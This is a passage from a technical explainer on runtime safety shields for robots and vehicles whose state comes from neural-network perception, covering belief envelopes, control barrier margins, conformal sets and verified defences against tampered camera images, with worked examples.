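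The shield therefore works with an invariant set whose members are lists of states. A list is *winning* if some strategy starting from it is certain to avoid every bad state, whatever the machine observes. Carr and colleagues compute the winning lists in advance. In their full version, the strategy must also reach a goal, which prevents the machine from ending up somewhere safe but useless. While the machine runs, the shield allows an action only if every list that could result from it is also winning. To guarantee that the machine avoids bad states, the model must include every transition that can really happen. Extra transitions don't weaken the guarantee, but they may make the shield block more actions.

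This scheme works poorly for learned perception because a neural network can give almost any output in almost any state, if only rarely. If the model includes all these rare mistakes, an observation rules out almost no states. If it leaves out the mistakes that never occurred in testing, the guarantee no longer holds, because a mistake that didn't occur in fifty test images may still occur in the next fifty. A strict set of possible states also doesn't show how likely each one is.

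### A set of beliefs

A monitor that tracks a belief updates it after every observation. Let $p_s$ be the predicted probability of state $s$ after the latest action, and let $r_s$ be the rate at which the network gives the observed output in that state. The new belief is

$$b_s = \frac{p_s r_s}{\sum_j p_j r_j}$$

The rates $r_s$ are uncertain, so Scarbro and Mangal estimate an interval for each one from labelled images. The monitor then has to carry a set of beliefs, called the *belief envelope*, from step to step.

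They give an example with two states and no motion. The current probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network gives the observed output at a rate between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1, and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is lowest when the old probability and $r_1$ are as low as possible and $r_2$ is as high as possible:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.54$$

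The opposite choices give the highest value:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{27}{31} \approx 0.87$$

Suppose an action is safe only in state 1, and the shield requires the probability of safety to be at least 0.6. The lowest possible probability is 0.54, so the shield blocks the action. A monitor that used only the middle of each interval would compute 0.73 and allow it. If the network gives the same output again, the range becomes 0.67 to 0.97, so the shield allows the action.

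The observation raised both ends of the range but also widened it, from 0.2 to 0.33. A set of beliefs can grow this way because each update uses uncertain rates, whereas intersecting a set of states with a new observation never enlarges the set. A set of beliefs also can't signal a fault by becoming empty if every output has some chance of occurring in every state.

### Why the exact set is too complicated

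With two states, the set of beliefs is a simple range. With more, it can take awkward shapes. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and the network has given two reports. In state A both reports are right, in state B one is wrong, and in state C both are wrong. If the network has a single unknown error rate $e$, the probabilities of the three states are in the proportions

$$(1-e)^2 : e(1-e) : e^2$$

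The belief is $(1, 0, 0)$ at $e = 0$ and $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ at $e = 0.5$. No error rate gives the belief halfway between these, $(\tfrac23, \tfrac16, \tfrac16)$, because B and C are equally likely only at those two error rates. The possible beliefs lie on a curve, so the set isn't convex, meaning a straight line between two of its points can leave the set.

Scarbro and Mangal also find that the number of corners grows exponentially with time, because each corner of the old set can combine with a high or a low rate in every state. Their model of the TaxiNet task has 16 states, so one corner can lead to as many as $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ combinations after one step and more than 4 billion after two.

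The method therefore uses *linear programs* to replace the exact set with a simpler one that contains it. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when all the limits on its variables are linear, and standard software solves such problems reliably. The method fixes some directions in advance and finds how far the set of new beliefs extends in each. In the paper, these directions are increases and decreases in the probability of each state, so the method finds the highest and lowest probability for each state.

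The belief formula isn't linear, since it multiplies two unknowns and then divides by a sum. To deal with the product $m = pr$, the method uses the known limits on $p$ and $r$. If $p$ is at least $p^-$ and $r$ is at least $r^-$, then $(p - p^-)(r - r^-)$ can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives a linear limit:

$$m \geq r^- p + p^- r - p^- r^-$$

The other pairs of limits give three more inequalities of this kind. Every true product satisfies all four, so the linear program doesn't exclude any possible belief. The method removes the division by rescaling all the variables so that the sum in the denominator equals a constant. One more linear program then finds the lowest probability, over the whole envelope, that a proposed action is safe. The same step-by-step argument used for sets of states proves that the envelope contains every possible belief.

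The envelope also allows the network's error rates to change from one step to the next, within their intervals. This protects against changing conditions, and the monitor needn't store the whole history, but it widens the envelope. In the two-state example, suppose the network gives the same output as before and then the opposite one. The probability of state 1 could be as low as 0.13 if the rates may change between the two outputs, but no lower than 0.20 if they are unknown but fixed. On TaxiNet, Scarbro and Mangal compared the envelope with randomly sampled beliefs. The envelope's lowest probability that an action was safe averaged 0.048 below the samples' lowest when the sampled rates could also change, and 0.063 below it when they were fixed.

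At every step, the method solves one linear program per direction (32 for TaxiNet's 16 states), plus others to find the limits on $p$. A step took 83.1 milliseconds on average, compared with 9.4 microseconds for updating a single belief. With a camera that takes ten images a second, that leaves 17 milliseconds per image for everything else. On two larger problems, with 82 and 344 states, the method was too slow to use.

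Scarbro and Mangal also tested a version that needs less computation. It keeps 500 sampled beliefs and tries 100 random choices of the rates at each step. This version took 21.2 milliseconds on TaxiNet and could handle the larger problems, but it doesn't have the same guarantee. The worst case among the samples can be safer than the true worst case, so this version may allow an action that the full envelope would block.

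## When should the monitor intervene, and how?

After each image, the monitor has a consistent set $X$ and the controller has proposed an action, $u_c$. The monitor must decide whether to allow $u_c$ and, if not, what the machine should do instead.

### Three checks

The monitor can compare $X$ with the invariant set $R$ in three ways:

$$\text{state check:}\quad x \in R\ \text{ for every } x \in X$$

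$$\text{action check:}\quad f(x, u_c) \in R\ \text{ for every } x \in X$$

$$\text{common-action check:}\quad \text{for some action } u,\ \ f(x, u) \in R\ \text{ for every } x \in X$$

If the motion model includes disturbances such as wind, the last two must also hold for every disturbance in the assumed range.

Suppose a car at 30 metres per second needs 75 metres to stop, and the obstacle is between 76 and 90 metres away. The state check passes. If the controller proposes to keep the current speed, the action check fails, because the car will cover 3 metres before the next image and may then have only 73 metres left. The common-action check passes, because full braking keeps the car in $R$ from any distance in this range. The monitor should therefore brake now, because if it waits for the state check to fail, the car may already be too close to stop.

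For a monitor with memory, the state check adds little. Once an action has passed the action check, every state in the next prediction lies in $R$, and a new image can only remove states from that prediction.

If every earlier action passed the check, the true state must still be in $R$, so a monitor without memory can drop all states outside $R$ from its latest set. Miao and colleagues do this, as do Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026) in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*. Dropping these states leaves more actions available, but it is dangerous if an assumption has failed. Suppose another driver cuts in 60 metres ahead of the car that needs 75, and the new set runs from 55 to 85 metres. Dropping everything below 75 removes the real distance and leaves a set that looks safe.

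### A safe action for each state, but none for all

If a set passes the state check, each state in it has a safe action, but there may be no single action that is safe for all of them, as with the plane that may be near either edge of the taxiway.

With three states, the conflict can be harder to see. Suppose a robot can go left, straight or right, and its position is uncertain. In state A there is a wall on its right, so it may go left or straight. In state B the wall is on its left, so it may go straight or right. In state C there is a pillar ahead, so it may go left or right.

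Every pair of states shares a safe action. Straight is safe in both A and B, left in both A and C, and right in both B and C. But no action is safe in all three, so a monitor that compared the states two at a time would wrongly report that the robot had a safe action.

The pillar causes this by leaving a gap in the middle of the allowed steering angles. If each state allowed an unbroken range of angles, checking the states in pairs would be enough, because if every two intervals in a finite collection on a line overlap, they all share a point.

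### Intersecting the allowed actions

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* builds its shield on the common-action check. It starts with a shield for a robot that always knows its true state. For each state $s$ and action $a$, a program called a model checker computes $\sigma(s,a)$, the lowest probability of failure within a fixed number of steps after taking $a$, assuming the best possible choices from then on. The shield allows the action if this probability is at most a threshold $\lambda$:

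$$\Delta(s) = \{a : \sigma(s,a) \leq \lambda\}$$

The taxiing task has 15 states and three actions, so this takes 45 calculations. While the robot runs, the shield allows only the actions that are in $\Delta(s)$ for every state in the conformal set. Fifteen states can form 32,767 non-empty sets, so it is easier to compute each intersection when it is needed than to store them all.

The table gives made-up failure probabilities for the robot with the walls and the pillar. With $\lambda = 10\%$, these probabilities produce the allowed actions described above.

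| True state | Left | Straight | Right | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wall on the right | 2% | 8% | 40% | left, straight |
| B, wall on the left | 30% | 5% | 3% | straight, right |
| C, pillar ahead | 4% | 25% | 9% | left, right |
| Worst case | 30% | 25% | 40% | none |

If the image rules out C, the shield allows the robot to go straight, with a failure probability of at most 8%. If all three states remain possible, the shield blocks every action.

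The numbers in such a table are optimistic because they are calculated as if the robot will know its true state from the next step onwards, which makes it easy to recover from a poor position. But the next image will produce another set of possible states, and those states may have no allowed action in common. The shield can therefore allow an action that leaves the robot with no allowed action at the next step.

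When several actions remain, the monitor still has to choose. It can keep the controller's proposal if that is among them, or choose the action whose worst case is best:

$$u = \arg\min_{a}\ \max_{s \in X}\ \sigma(s,a)$$

With a threshold of 30%, the shield in the example would allow left and straight, and under this rule the robot would go straight, because the worst-case risk is 25% for straight and 30% for left. If the rule searches all actions instead of only the allowed ones, it also works when the shield has blocked every action. The robot would then take the action with the lowest worst-case risk, even though that risk is above its designers' limit.

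A monitor can use a belief to resolve some conflicts that it couldn't resolve with a set alone. Suppose it gives A a probability of 60%, B 35% and C 5%. Going straight is allowed in A and B, so it is allowed with probability 95%. If the required level is 90% and there is no uncertainty about the belief, Scarbro and Mangal's shield would let the robot go straight. When their shield blocks the controller's action, it substitutes a random one from those it allows. This is simple, but it ignores how much safer one allowed action may be than another.

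### When every action is blocked

A shield is *stuck* when it blocks every available action. In the mathematical model, the run ends there, but a real car keeps moving even after its shield has rejected braking, steering and coasting.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* lists several responses, such as taking another reading, going straight, halting or alerting a human operator, but leaves them outside its scope. None is always safe. A plane near the edge of a taxiway and pointing outwards will leave the taxiway if it goes straight. Halting is usually safe on an empty taxiway but not always in fast traffic. A human operator needs time to understand the situation.

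Another reading can help a great deal. In the three-state example, ruling out any one state leaves two that share a safe action. But whatever the machine does while it waits must be safe from every possible state. A second image taken from nearly the same place in the same light may produce the same error and rule out nothing. A reading from a different sensor or position is more likely to help.

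Some shields can end up blocking every available action even with perfect perception. Suppose a shield looks five steps ahead, and a robot is about to enter a one-way lane that ends in a drop six steps beyond the entrance. The shield allows this because the robot can't fall within five steps of entering. At the next step, the only available action leads to a point five steps from the drop, so the shield blocks it. A longer lookahead would have kept the robot out of this lane, and an invariant set would have excluded the entrance.

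Older shields of this kind avoid getting stuck by comparing each action with the safest one in the same state, so they always allow at least one action, even if it is almost certain to end in failure. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses a fixed threshold instead, and suggests treating a stuck shield as an early warning that continuing under automatic control is risky. Designers can also estimate before deployment how often the shield will get stuck. On TaxiNet, for example, Scarbro and Mangal found that the shield of Carr and colleagues, which tracks only which states are possible, had no winning list. Every list it could reach contained states that require conflicting actions, so it blocked the plane almost from the first step.

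### The fallback must work from every possible state

When perception is uncertain, the true state could be any state in the monitor's set when the fallback takes over. The fallback must therefore be safe from all of them, including those the monitor estimates to be unlikely.

Braking in lane may be safe in every possible state when pulling onto the hard shoulder is not. If one possible state has a stopped vehicle on the shoulder, pulling over is unsafe, even if it would be the best choice in all the other states. A fallback that steers using the same neural network must also remain safe for every later output the network might produce.

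If the monitor waits until the shield has blocked every action, the fallback's first action is blocked too. The monitor should therefore check, before it lets the controller's action through, that the fallback would still work from every state the action could lead to. If it would, the machine can safely continue for one more step. The next image can only shrink the predicted set of states, so the fallback will still work from those that remain. Sinha and colleagues' drone followed the same principle by keeping a landing plan ready as it crossed the road.

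### Acting on the riskiest state

Miao and colleagues avoid searching through the actions. Their monitor finds the riskiest state in the consistent set, and the car then acts as if that state were true. A *risk function* $J$ gives each state a number, and the monitor picks

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x \,\in\, M^{-1}(y)\, \cap\, R} J(x)$$

It replaces the network's output with the values that perfect perception would report at $\hat{x}$ and passes them to the existing controller, which needs no changes.

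This is safe if the risk function $J$ meets a *monotonicity condition*. For any two safe states $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $J(x_1) \geq J(x_2)$, any action that keeps the machine in $R$ from the riskier state $x_1$ must also keep it in $R$ from $x_2$.

The proof has four steps:

1. The true state $x_t$ is in $R$. By containment it is also in $M^{-1}(y)$, so the monitor has at least one state to choose from.
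2. The chosen state $\hat{x}$ is in $R$. The controller is safe with perfect perception, so the action $u$ that it takes for $\hat{x}$ satisfies $f(\hat{x}, u) \in R$.
3. The monitor chose the state with the highest risk, so $J(\hat{x}) \geq J(x_t)$.
4. By the monotonicity condition, $u$ also keeps the machine in $R$ from the true state, so $f(x_t, u) \in R$. The same argument then applies at the next step.

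The monotonicity condition requires the sets of safe actions to be nested. The riskiest state has the smallest set, and every other state allows at least those actions, so the states always have a safe action in common. In the three-state example, neither {left, straight} nor {straight, right} contains the other, so no risk function can meet the condition.

The rule works well for following distance. For two cars at given speeds, any action that is safe with a gap of 20 metres is also safe with a gap of 30. The monitor can therefore use the smallest possible gap as the riskiest state, and the car brakes earlier than it would have using the network's estimate.

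The choice is less obvious if the closing speed is also uncertain. Suppose the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed and the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared. In one possible state, the gap is 20 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, so the car needs 8.3 metres to avoid a collision. In another, the gap is 36 metres and closing at 20 metres per second, so it needs 33.3 metres. If the car coasts for a fifth of a second before braking, the first gap shrinks to 18 metres, which is still enough, but the second shrinks to 32 metres, which is not. The state with the larger gap is therefore riskier, and a rule that considered only the smallest gap would let the car coast.

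### Both sides of the lane

Distance from the lane centre, $|d|$, seems an equally natural measure of risk. Miao and colleagues use it to illustrate the condition by comparing a car at the edge of the lane with one at the centre, both going straight. Comparing two states on opposite sides of the centre would be a fairer test.

Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide, so the middle of the car must stay within 1.75 metres of the lane's centre. The consistent set contains two states, one 1.5 metres to the left ($+1.5$) and one 1.4 metres to the right ($-1.4$). The rule picks $+1.5$ as the riskier state, so the controller moves the car half a metre to the right. If the car was really at $-1.4$, it is now at $-1.9$ and has left the lane.

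The monotonicity condition fails here because steering right is safe from the higher-risk state but unsafe from the lower-risk one. A different risk function wouldn't help, because neither state's set of safe actions contains the other's. The car at $+1.5$ can't move half a metre left, and the car at $-1.4$ can't move half a metre right.

Here, going straight is safe from both states, so the common-action check would have kept the car in the lane, whereas the riskiest-state rule steers it out. If gusts can move the car by up to $w$ metres either way before the next image, the set grows from 2.9 metres wide to $2.9 + 2w$, which fits in the lane only if $w$ is at most 0.3 metres. With stronger gusts, no single steering command is safe from both states, although each state has a safe command of its own.

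The proof compares only the chosen state with the true one, so the condition doesn't have to hold for every pair of states. The rule is safe for a set from $+0.9$ to $+1.5$, because steering right by half a metre is safe at every position in that set. The rule becomes dangerous when the set is wide enough that a correction for one side can push the car over the other edge.

The risk function in Miao and colleagues' experiments has another weakness. It takes the largest of three terms, for heading, lane position and the gap to the car ahead. Each term is a weight divided by the distance left to the unsafe limit, and lane position and gap have equal weights. A car in a 3.5-metre lane is never more than 1.75 metres from the lane limit. If the formula uses metres for both distances, the gap can therefore decide which state is riskiest only when the car is within 1.75 metres of a collision. Otherwise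 the monitor picks the state with the worst heading or lane position, regardless of the gap. Miao and colleagues chose the weights by trial and error to satisfy the condition, but don't prove that the weights satisfy it.

The rule still prevented failure in most of the simulated scenarios that had failed without correction, probably because few sets stretched across most of the lane. The corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception. In one run, the corrected car steered almost exactly as a car with perfect perception would have, until a bend where the set widened and the correction became large. A mistake about which side of the lane the car was on would matter most there.

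### A safety margin that grows with the error

Many robots adjust their controls hundreds of times a second, and engineers usually describe them with continuous equations instead of steps. The usual safety filter for such a robot uses a *control barrier function*, $B(x)$, which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows an action $u$ if

$$\dot{B}(x,u) \geq -\alpha B(x)$$

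where $\dot{B}$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The robot may approach the edge, but it must slow its approach as it gets closer, and at the edge $B$ can't fall any further. At each moment, the filter picks the allowed action closest to the one that the main controller proposed.

If the true state is uncertain, one action must satisfy this inequality for every possible state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, state this requirement, which is the common-action check in continuous time. They then replace it with a simpler test at the estimated state $\hat{x}$, with an added margin:

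$$\dot{B}(\hat{x},u) + \alpha B(\hat{x}) \geq \varepsilon\,(L_1 + L_2\|u\|)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible error in the estimate, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ bound how fast the left-hand side can change as the state changes. If the estimate is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the left-hand side is lower at the true state than at the estimate by no more than the margin, so it is still at least zero, as the original inequality requires. The margin covers errors from any cause, including a manipulated image, as long as they stay within $\varepsilon$.

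Suppose a robot must stay at least 5 metres from a wall, and the controller directly sets its speed $u$ towards the wall. Then $B = x - 5$, where $x$ is the distance to the wall, and $\dot{B} = -u$. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the distance is known to be exactly 20 metres, the filter allows a speed of up to $0.5 \times 15 = 7.5$ metres per second. If the distance may be wrong by up to 4 metres, the margin is $4 \times 0.5 = 2$, and the limit falls to 5.5 metres per second. A robot that assumed the riskiest distance, 16 metres, would get the same limit.

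$L_2$ is zero in this example because a given speed has the same effect at every distance. When an action's effect depends on the state, a large action has a more uncertain effect and needs a larger margin. The larger margin can make hard steering less acceptable when the robot needs it.

### Where no margin is enough

Nanayakkara and colleagues give a simple example of a system that must stay between $-1$ and $1$ and drifts away from the centre if left alone. Its equation is $\dot{x} = x + u$, its barrier function is $B = 1 - x^2$, and $\alpha$ is 1. Working out $\dot{B}$ turns the ordinary condition into

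$$1 - 3x^2 - 2xu \geq 0$$

If the true state is $0.8$, the action must be at most $-0.575$. If it is $-0.8$, the action must be at least $0.575$. An estimate of zero with a possible error of 0.8 includes both states, so no action meets both limits. The largest error the system can tolerate at an estimate of zero is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58.

A safe action is easier to choose when the estimate is closer to the edge, even though the system may be in more danger there. With an estimate of 0.9 and the same error, the possible states inside the band run from 0.1 to 1, and $u = -1$ is safe for all of them. Similarly, an uncertain position near the middle of a lane can leave the monitor with no steering direction that is safe for every possible position.

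Nanayakkara and colleagues prove that a common safe action always exists if pushing harder in one direction never reduces $B$ anywhere in the safe set. Braking for an obstacle ahead meets this condition, since braking harder never makes the car less safe from it. The proof assumes that actions can be as large as necessary, but real brakes have a maximum force.

They also show that finding an action at each moment that is safe for every possible state isn't enough. In a simulation with a constant error limit of 0.5, the filter always chose the smallest such action, but several runs still drifted into a region where none existed. The original safe set was invariant for a controller that knew the state but not for one that had to work from estimates.

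The remedy is to add a second barrier, which keeps the system in a region where the direction of a safe push is clear. The second barrier may need a third to protect it, and so on. In the simulation, two were enough to keep the system out of both the unsafe region and the region without a common action. The safe set there was the outside of an ellipse, as when a robot avoids an obstacle, so pushing the system further away satisfied both barriers. The proof doesn't cover the band from $-1$ to $1$, which has the same shape as the safe set in lane keeping. Keeping the system clearly to one side of the band's centre requires an outward push, which can conflict with the inward push needed to keep it inside the band.

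Engineers often handle the case where no action satisfies the safety inequality by adding a *slack variable* to the filter, as Dean and colleagues do. The filter can then violate the inequality at a heavy penalty, so it always returns some action. This prevents the software from failing but doesn't make the action safe. A nonzero slack value means the filter is stuck in the earlier sense, which is a reason to start the fallback if there is still time.

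### Building the fallback into the filter

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined the error margin with a fallback and tested the result on a real Segway. The Segway had to stop before a line 2 metres from its starting point, using a camera to estimate its position. A Segway slows down by leaning back, and to lean back it must first drive its wheels further forward, so it has to start braking before it reaches the line.

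The fallback was a simple controller that balanced the Segway upright. The filter simulated one second of this fallback from the estimated state and required that the path stay behind the line and end in a state that the fallback could hold. With the margin for error added, the filter required this for every true state within 0.4 metres of the estimate. The whole calculation ran 250 times a second on the Segway's own computer.

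When the researchers drove the Segway toward the line at 1 metre per second, the ordinary filter kept its *estimated* position behind the line, but the Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the margin, both the estimated and actual positions stayed behind the line. The test supports the method for simple, nearly constant errors. The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the team estimated some of the margin's constants by sampling states in a simulator and taking the steepest slope they found. If there were a steeper slope between the samples, the margin would be too small.

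*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the idea to machines with limited brakes and motors. The method shrinks the region allowed for the estimated state so that, for any estimate inside it, the true state is safe and at least one safe controller is available.

### How large should the margin be?

A margin based on the worst possible error can rule out every action. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, point out that a system with an ordinary barrier function may have no measurement-robust one if the error is too large. Their alternative adds a margin that doesn't depend on the error bound. The safe set then stays invariant under small errors, while larger errors can take the machine outside it by a limited amount. This compromise is sensible if the robot can cross the boundary slightly without harm, but less so if crossing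 it means hitting a wall.

They simulated a robot in a corridor 2 metres wide, with a planned path that ran outside it and errors that made the robot seem further inside than it was. The ordinary filter let the robot leave the corridor with errors as small as 0.1. A strong margin prevented this but, with the same small error, kept the robot so close to the middle that it barely followed its path. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) reduces this excess caution by adjusting the margin as the machine drives, and demonstrates the method on a tracked vehicle among several obstacles.

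*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) instead widens the margin as the network's estimated uncertainty rises. On ordinary data, the method finds the largest ratio of actual error to uncertainty score. In operation, it multiplies each new score by that ratio to get $\varepsilon$. Yun and Azizan tested it on a simulated model car whose laser-based network was trained only on small round obstacles, using large squares, triangles and stars as the test obstacles. The ordinary filter collided in 18% of 1,000 runs, while the adaptive filter had no collisions with either of two uncertainty measures.

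The two versions otherwise behaved very differently. One measured how much several separately trained networks disagreed, and its car got stuck in 66.3% of runs. The other compared each new image's effect on a single network with the effect of the training data, and its car got stuck in only 3.9%. The first was slightly better at recognising unusual obstacles, but it responded with such large margins that the car often couldn't find a way past.

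With the second version, the car avoided collisions even though the margin contained the true distance to the obstacle only 20.6% of the time and the true direction 54.4% of the time. The assumption behind the safety proof was usually false, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would do in a harder test. The method also discards calibration examples with unusual uncertainty scores before it computes the ratio, including some in which the network was confident and wrong. When Yun and Azizan kept the discarded examples, the margin grew and the car got stuck in 71.7% of runs.

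## What if the camera images have been tampered with?

The safety margin of Dean and colleagues covers a manipulated image as long as the resulting error stays within the assumed limit. Measurements on ordinary images can't establish that limit, because an attacker looks for the change that does the most harm.

Suppose a network estimates distance by adding up the brightness of 128 pixels with equal weights, and the largest change an attacker can make to one pixel moves the estimate by 0.1 metres. If random noise changes every pixel by that amount, up or down with equal chance, most of the changes cancel and the estimate typically moves by $0.1 \times \sqrt{128}$, or about 1.1 metres. If an attacker changes every pixel in the same direction, the estimate moves by 12.8 metres, although each pixel changes by the same amount as before. The ratio of the attacker's effect to that of random noise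 grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so for a 640 by 480 image it would be over 550.

Conformal sets have the same weakness, because errors chosen by an attacker aren't exchangeable with the calibration errors. In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the total reward in three small simulated games and calibrated the intervals for 90% coverage. When they altered each input by up to 0.04, coverage fell to 74.5%, 76.8% and 84.1%. In the worst case, the intervals were only 2% longer than under an attack a quarter as strong, so their length gave almost no sign of the problem. In photo classification tests, coverage fell only to between 87% and 89%.

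Engineers can include attacked images in the calibration data. Qian and Xing (2025) found in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* that coverage then varies predictably with the strength of the attack used in calibration, and can stay near its target over a range of later attacks. A margin set this way still depends on which attacks the engineers tried. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) leaves the ordinary sets unchanged and calculates how far their coverage could fall under attack, using networks in which a small change in the image can change the output only by a limited amount.

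### Bounding the output for every nearby image

*Neural network verification* can bound the effect of an attack without knowing how the attacker chose it. The software takes an image and computes lower and upper limits on the network's output that hold for every image whose pixels each differ from the given one by at most $\varepsilon$. It passes whole ranges of values through the network's layers because there are too many images to try one by one. Even 128 pixels with only two possible values each give $2^{128}$ combinations.

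Simple ranges can become much too wide. Suppose a pixel $z$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one neuron computes $2z$, another computes $z$, and the output is the difference. The neurons' ranges are 0.8 to 1.2 and 0.4 to 0.6, so subtracting them gives 0.2 to 0.8. But the output equals $z$, so it stays between 0.4 and 0.6. CROWN avoids this problem by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the pixels, so that $2z - z$ becomes $z$. Straight lines can only approximate a neuron's response where it bends, so the bounds are looser there, but they still enclose every possible output.

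The monitor has only the tampered image, not the original. However, if the attacker changed no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, the original is within $\varepsilon$ of the tampered image. The verified limits, $y^-$ and $y^+$, therefore enclose what the network would have reported for the original. If the network's error on untampered images is at most $b$, the true state lies in

$$X = [\,y^- - b,\ \ y^+ + b\,]$$

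For example, a network might estimate that a plane is 7 metres from the centreline. If verification gives limits of 5.5 and 8.5 metres and $b$ is 0.5, the plane's true distance is between 5 and 9 metres.

Jeary and colleagues build their sets this way, with a conformal margin in place of $b$. In the game where coverage had fallen to 74.5%, this raised it to 98.5% but made the intervals about 75% longer. In a second version, they run the verification during calibration to find the worst score an allowed change could produce for each example. The deployed monitor then needs no verification, but engineers must recalibrate it if they change $\varepsilon$.

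### The GUARDIAN filter

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) uses a set of this kind to decide when to override a controller. Its filter also needs a *safety value*, $V(x)$, which measures how close to failure the machine will come from state $x$ under the best possible control and worst-case disturbances, such as wind. A negative value means that the worst disturbances can force a failure.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes these values before deployment by working backwards in time. Let $c(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest failure, counted as negative if the machine has already failed. The calculation starts with $V = c$ at the final step $T$ and then repeats

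$$V_k(x) = \min\Big(c(x),\ \max_u \min_w V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big)$$

until the values settle. The states with $V \geq 0$ form the largest possible invariant set $R$.

For example, a plane might roll at 5 metres per second on a runway that extends 10 metres to each side of the centreline. If it has a 5-metre wheelbase and can steer by up to 12 degrees, its tightest turn has a radius of about 23.5 metres. When the plane is 9 metres from the centreline, it is 1 metre from the edge. If it points outwards by 10 degrees there, it drifts another 0.36 metres before it is parallel to the runway, so its safety value without disturbances is 0.64. If it points outwards by 20 degrees from the same position, it drifts 1.42 metres and leaves the runway, so the value is $-0.42$.

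The standard method assumes that the controller knows the true state, as Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, explain. GUARDIAN therefore checks the proposed action against the worst state in $X$:

$$\Phi(X,u) = \min_{x \in X,\ w} V\big(f(x,u,w)\big)$$

If $\Phi$ is zero or more, the action goes through. Otherwise, the filter applies the action with the highest $\Phi$.

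### Safe even when the check fails

Sometimes even the highest $\Phi$ is negative, which means no action is safe from every state in $X$. Rober and colleagues prove that the machine still stays safe if two assumptions hold.

Suppose $X$ includes both positions of the plane from the last example. The best action is a full turn back towards the centreline. Its worst case is about $-0.42$, because no action can keep the plane on the runway if it points outwards by 20 degrees. But if the plane has been in $R$ until now, it can't be in that position, and the same turn keeps it on the runway in the other position, where it points outwards by 10 degrees.

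The general proof has four steps:

1. The true state is in $R$, so some action $u^\dagger$ keeps it there. The monitor doesn't know which one, because it doesn't know the true state.
2. Near the edge of $R$, pushing the control in one direction never lowers the safety value for any state in $X$. For the plane, this direction is towards the centreline.
3. If every action has a negative worst case, the filter pushes the control as far as it will go in that direction. The unknown action $u^\dagger$ can't go any further.
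4. Moving from $u^\dagger$ to this full push therefore can't lower the value at the true state. That value was at least zero under $u^\dagger$, so the machine stays in $R$.

The first assumption is that the helpful direction in step 2 exists. This means that $V$ must be smooth near the edge of $R$, and any convex set of states there must share a control direction that never lowers $V$. Engineers can check this before deployment. The second assumption is that $\varepsilon$ and $b$ are small enough that, whenever the proposed action fails the check, all of $X$ is near the edge and the states one step later are too. The monitor must check this at runtime because the size of $X$ depends on the image.

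These assumptions rule out the case where the plane could be near either edge, but they can still allow very large errors. For a simple system that moves along a line, Rober and colleagues show that $X$ may extend past one end of $R$ but not both.

Unlike the proof of Nanayakkara and colleagues, GUARDIAN's proof works with limited steering, because only the true state needs a safe action.

### Testing the filter

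The main test was a version of the TaxiNet task, with 8 by 16 pixel images from a flight simulator and a new steering command every 0.1 seconds. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.021. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about five of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image. The attack steered the plane off the runway when there was no filter, but the plane stayed on the runway with GUARDIAN. The calculations took about 0.032 seconds per step on an ordinary desktop processor.

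To check the theorem, Rober and colleagues followed 100,000 sampled paths through the protected run, with random starting states and disturbances. At each step, they moved any sample that had left $X$ back into it, so that it still matched the images. Between 233 and 236 metres along the runway, $X$ extended outside the safe set. The filter commanded the hardest possible right turn, and every sample stayed safe. All the samples shared one attacked sequence of images, so the test supports the theorem but doesn't measure how GUARDIAN would perform against 100,000 different attacks.

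In the second test, a simulated vehicle had to stay inside a square 10 metres wide. A network estimated its position and velocity from its distances to four landmarks, and an attacker could alter each distance by up to 0.05. The attack made the vehicle seem closer to the centre than it was, so it drifted outwards. An ordinary reachability filter, which treated the estimate as correct, did not always keep the vehicle inside the square. GUARDIAN kept it inside in all 20 runs with each of two landmark layouts.

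One layout was easier to attack because most of its landmarks lay along a diagonal, so their distances fixed the vehicle's position well along that line but poorly across it. The verified sets were larger where a separate geometric calculation also showed that the measurements were more fragile. GUARDIAN was more cautious there, an adjustment that a single error limit couldn't make.

Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with the barrier-function filters of Dean, Nanayakkara and Daş and their colleagues, none of which is designed specifically for attacks. The test system moved along a line and had to stay between $-1$ and $1$. A change of 0.1 in the sensor reading could shift the estimate by about 0.4 at the lower end, compared with about 0.02 near the upper end.

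With an error of 0.1, Nanayakkara's filter was equally cautious at both ends, and Daş's adaptive version crossed the lower limit. Dean's filter used the same state bounds as GUARDIAN but kept the system further from its target. With an error of 0.2, Dean's filter sometimes found no valid action, and Nanayakkara's and Daş's filters no longer protected the original safe set. GUARDIAN kept the system safe at both error levels. The comparison clearly shows the theorem's benefit, but the system is simple enough that the first assumption can be proved on paper.

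### Larger machines and larger images

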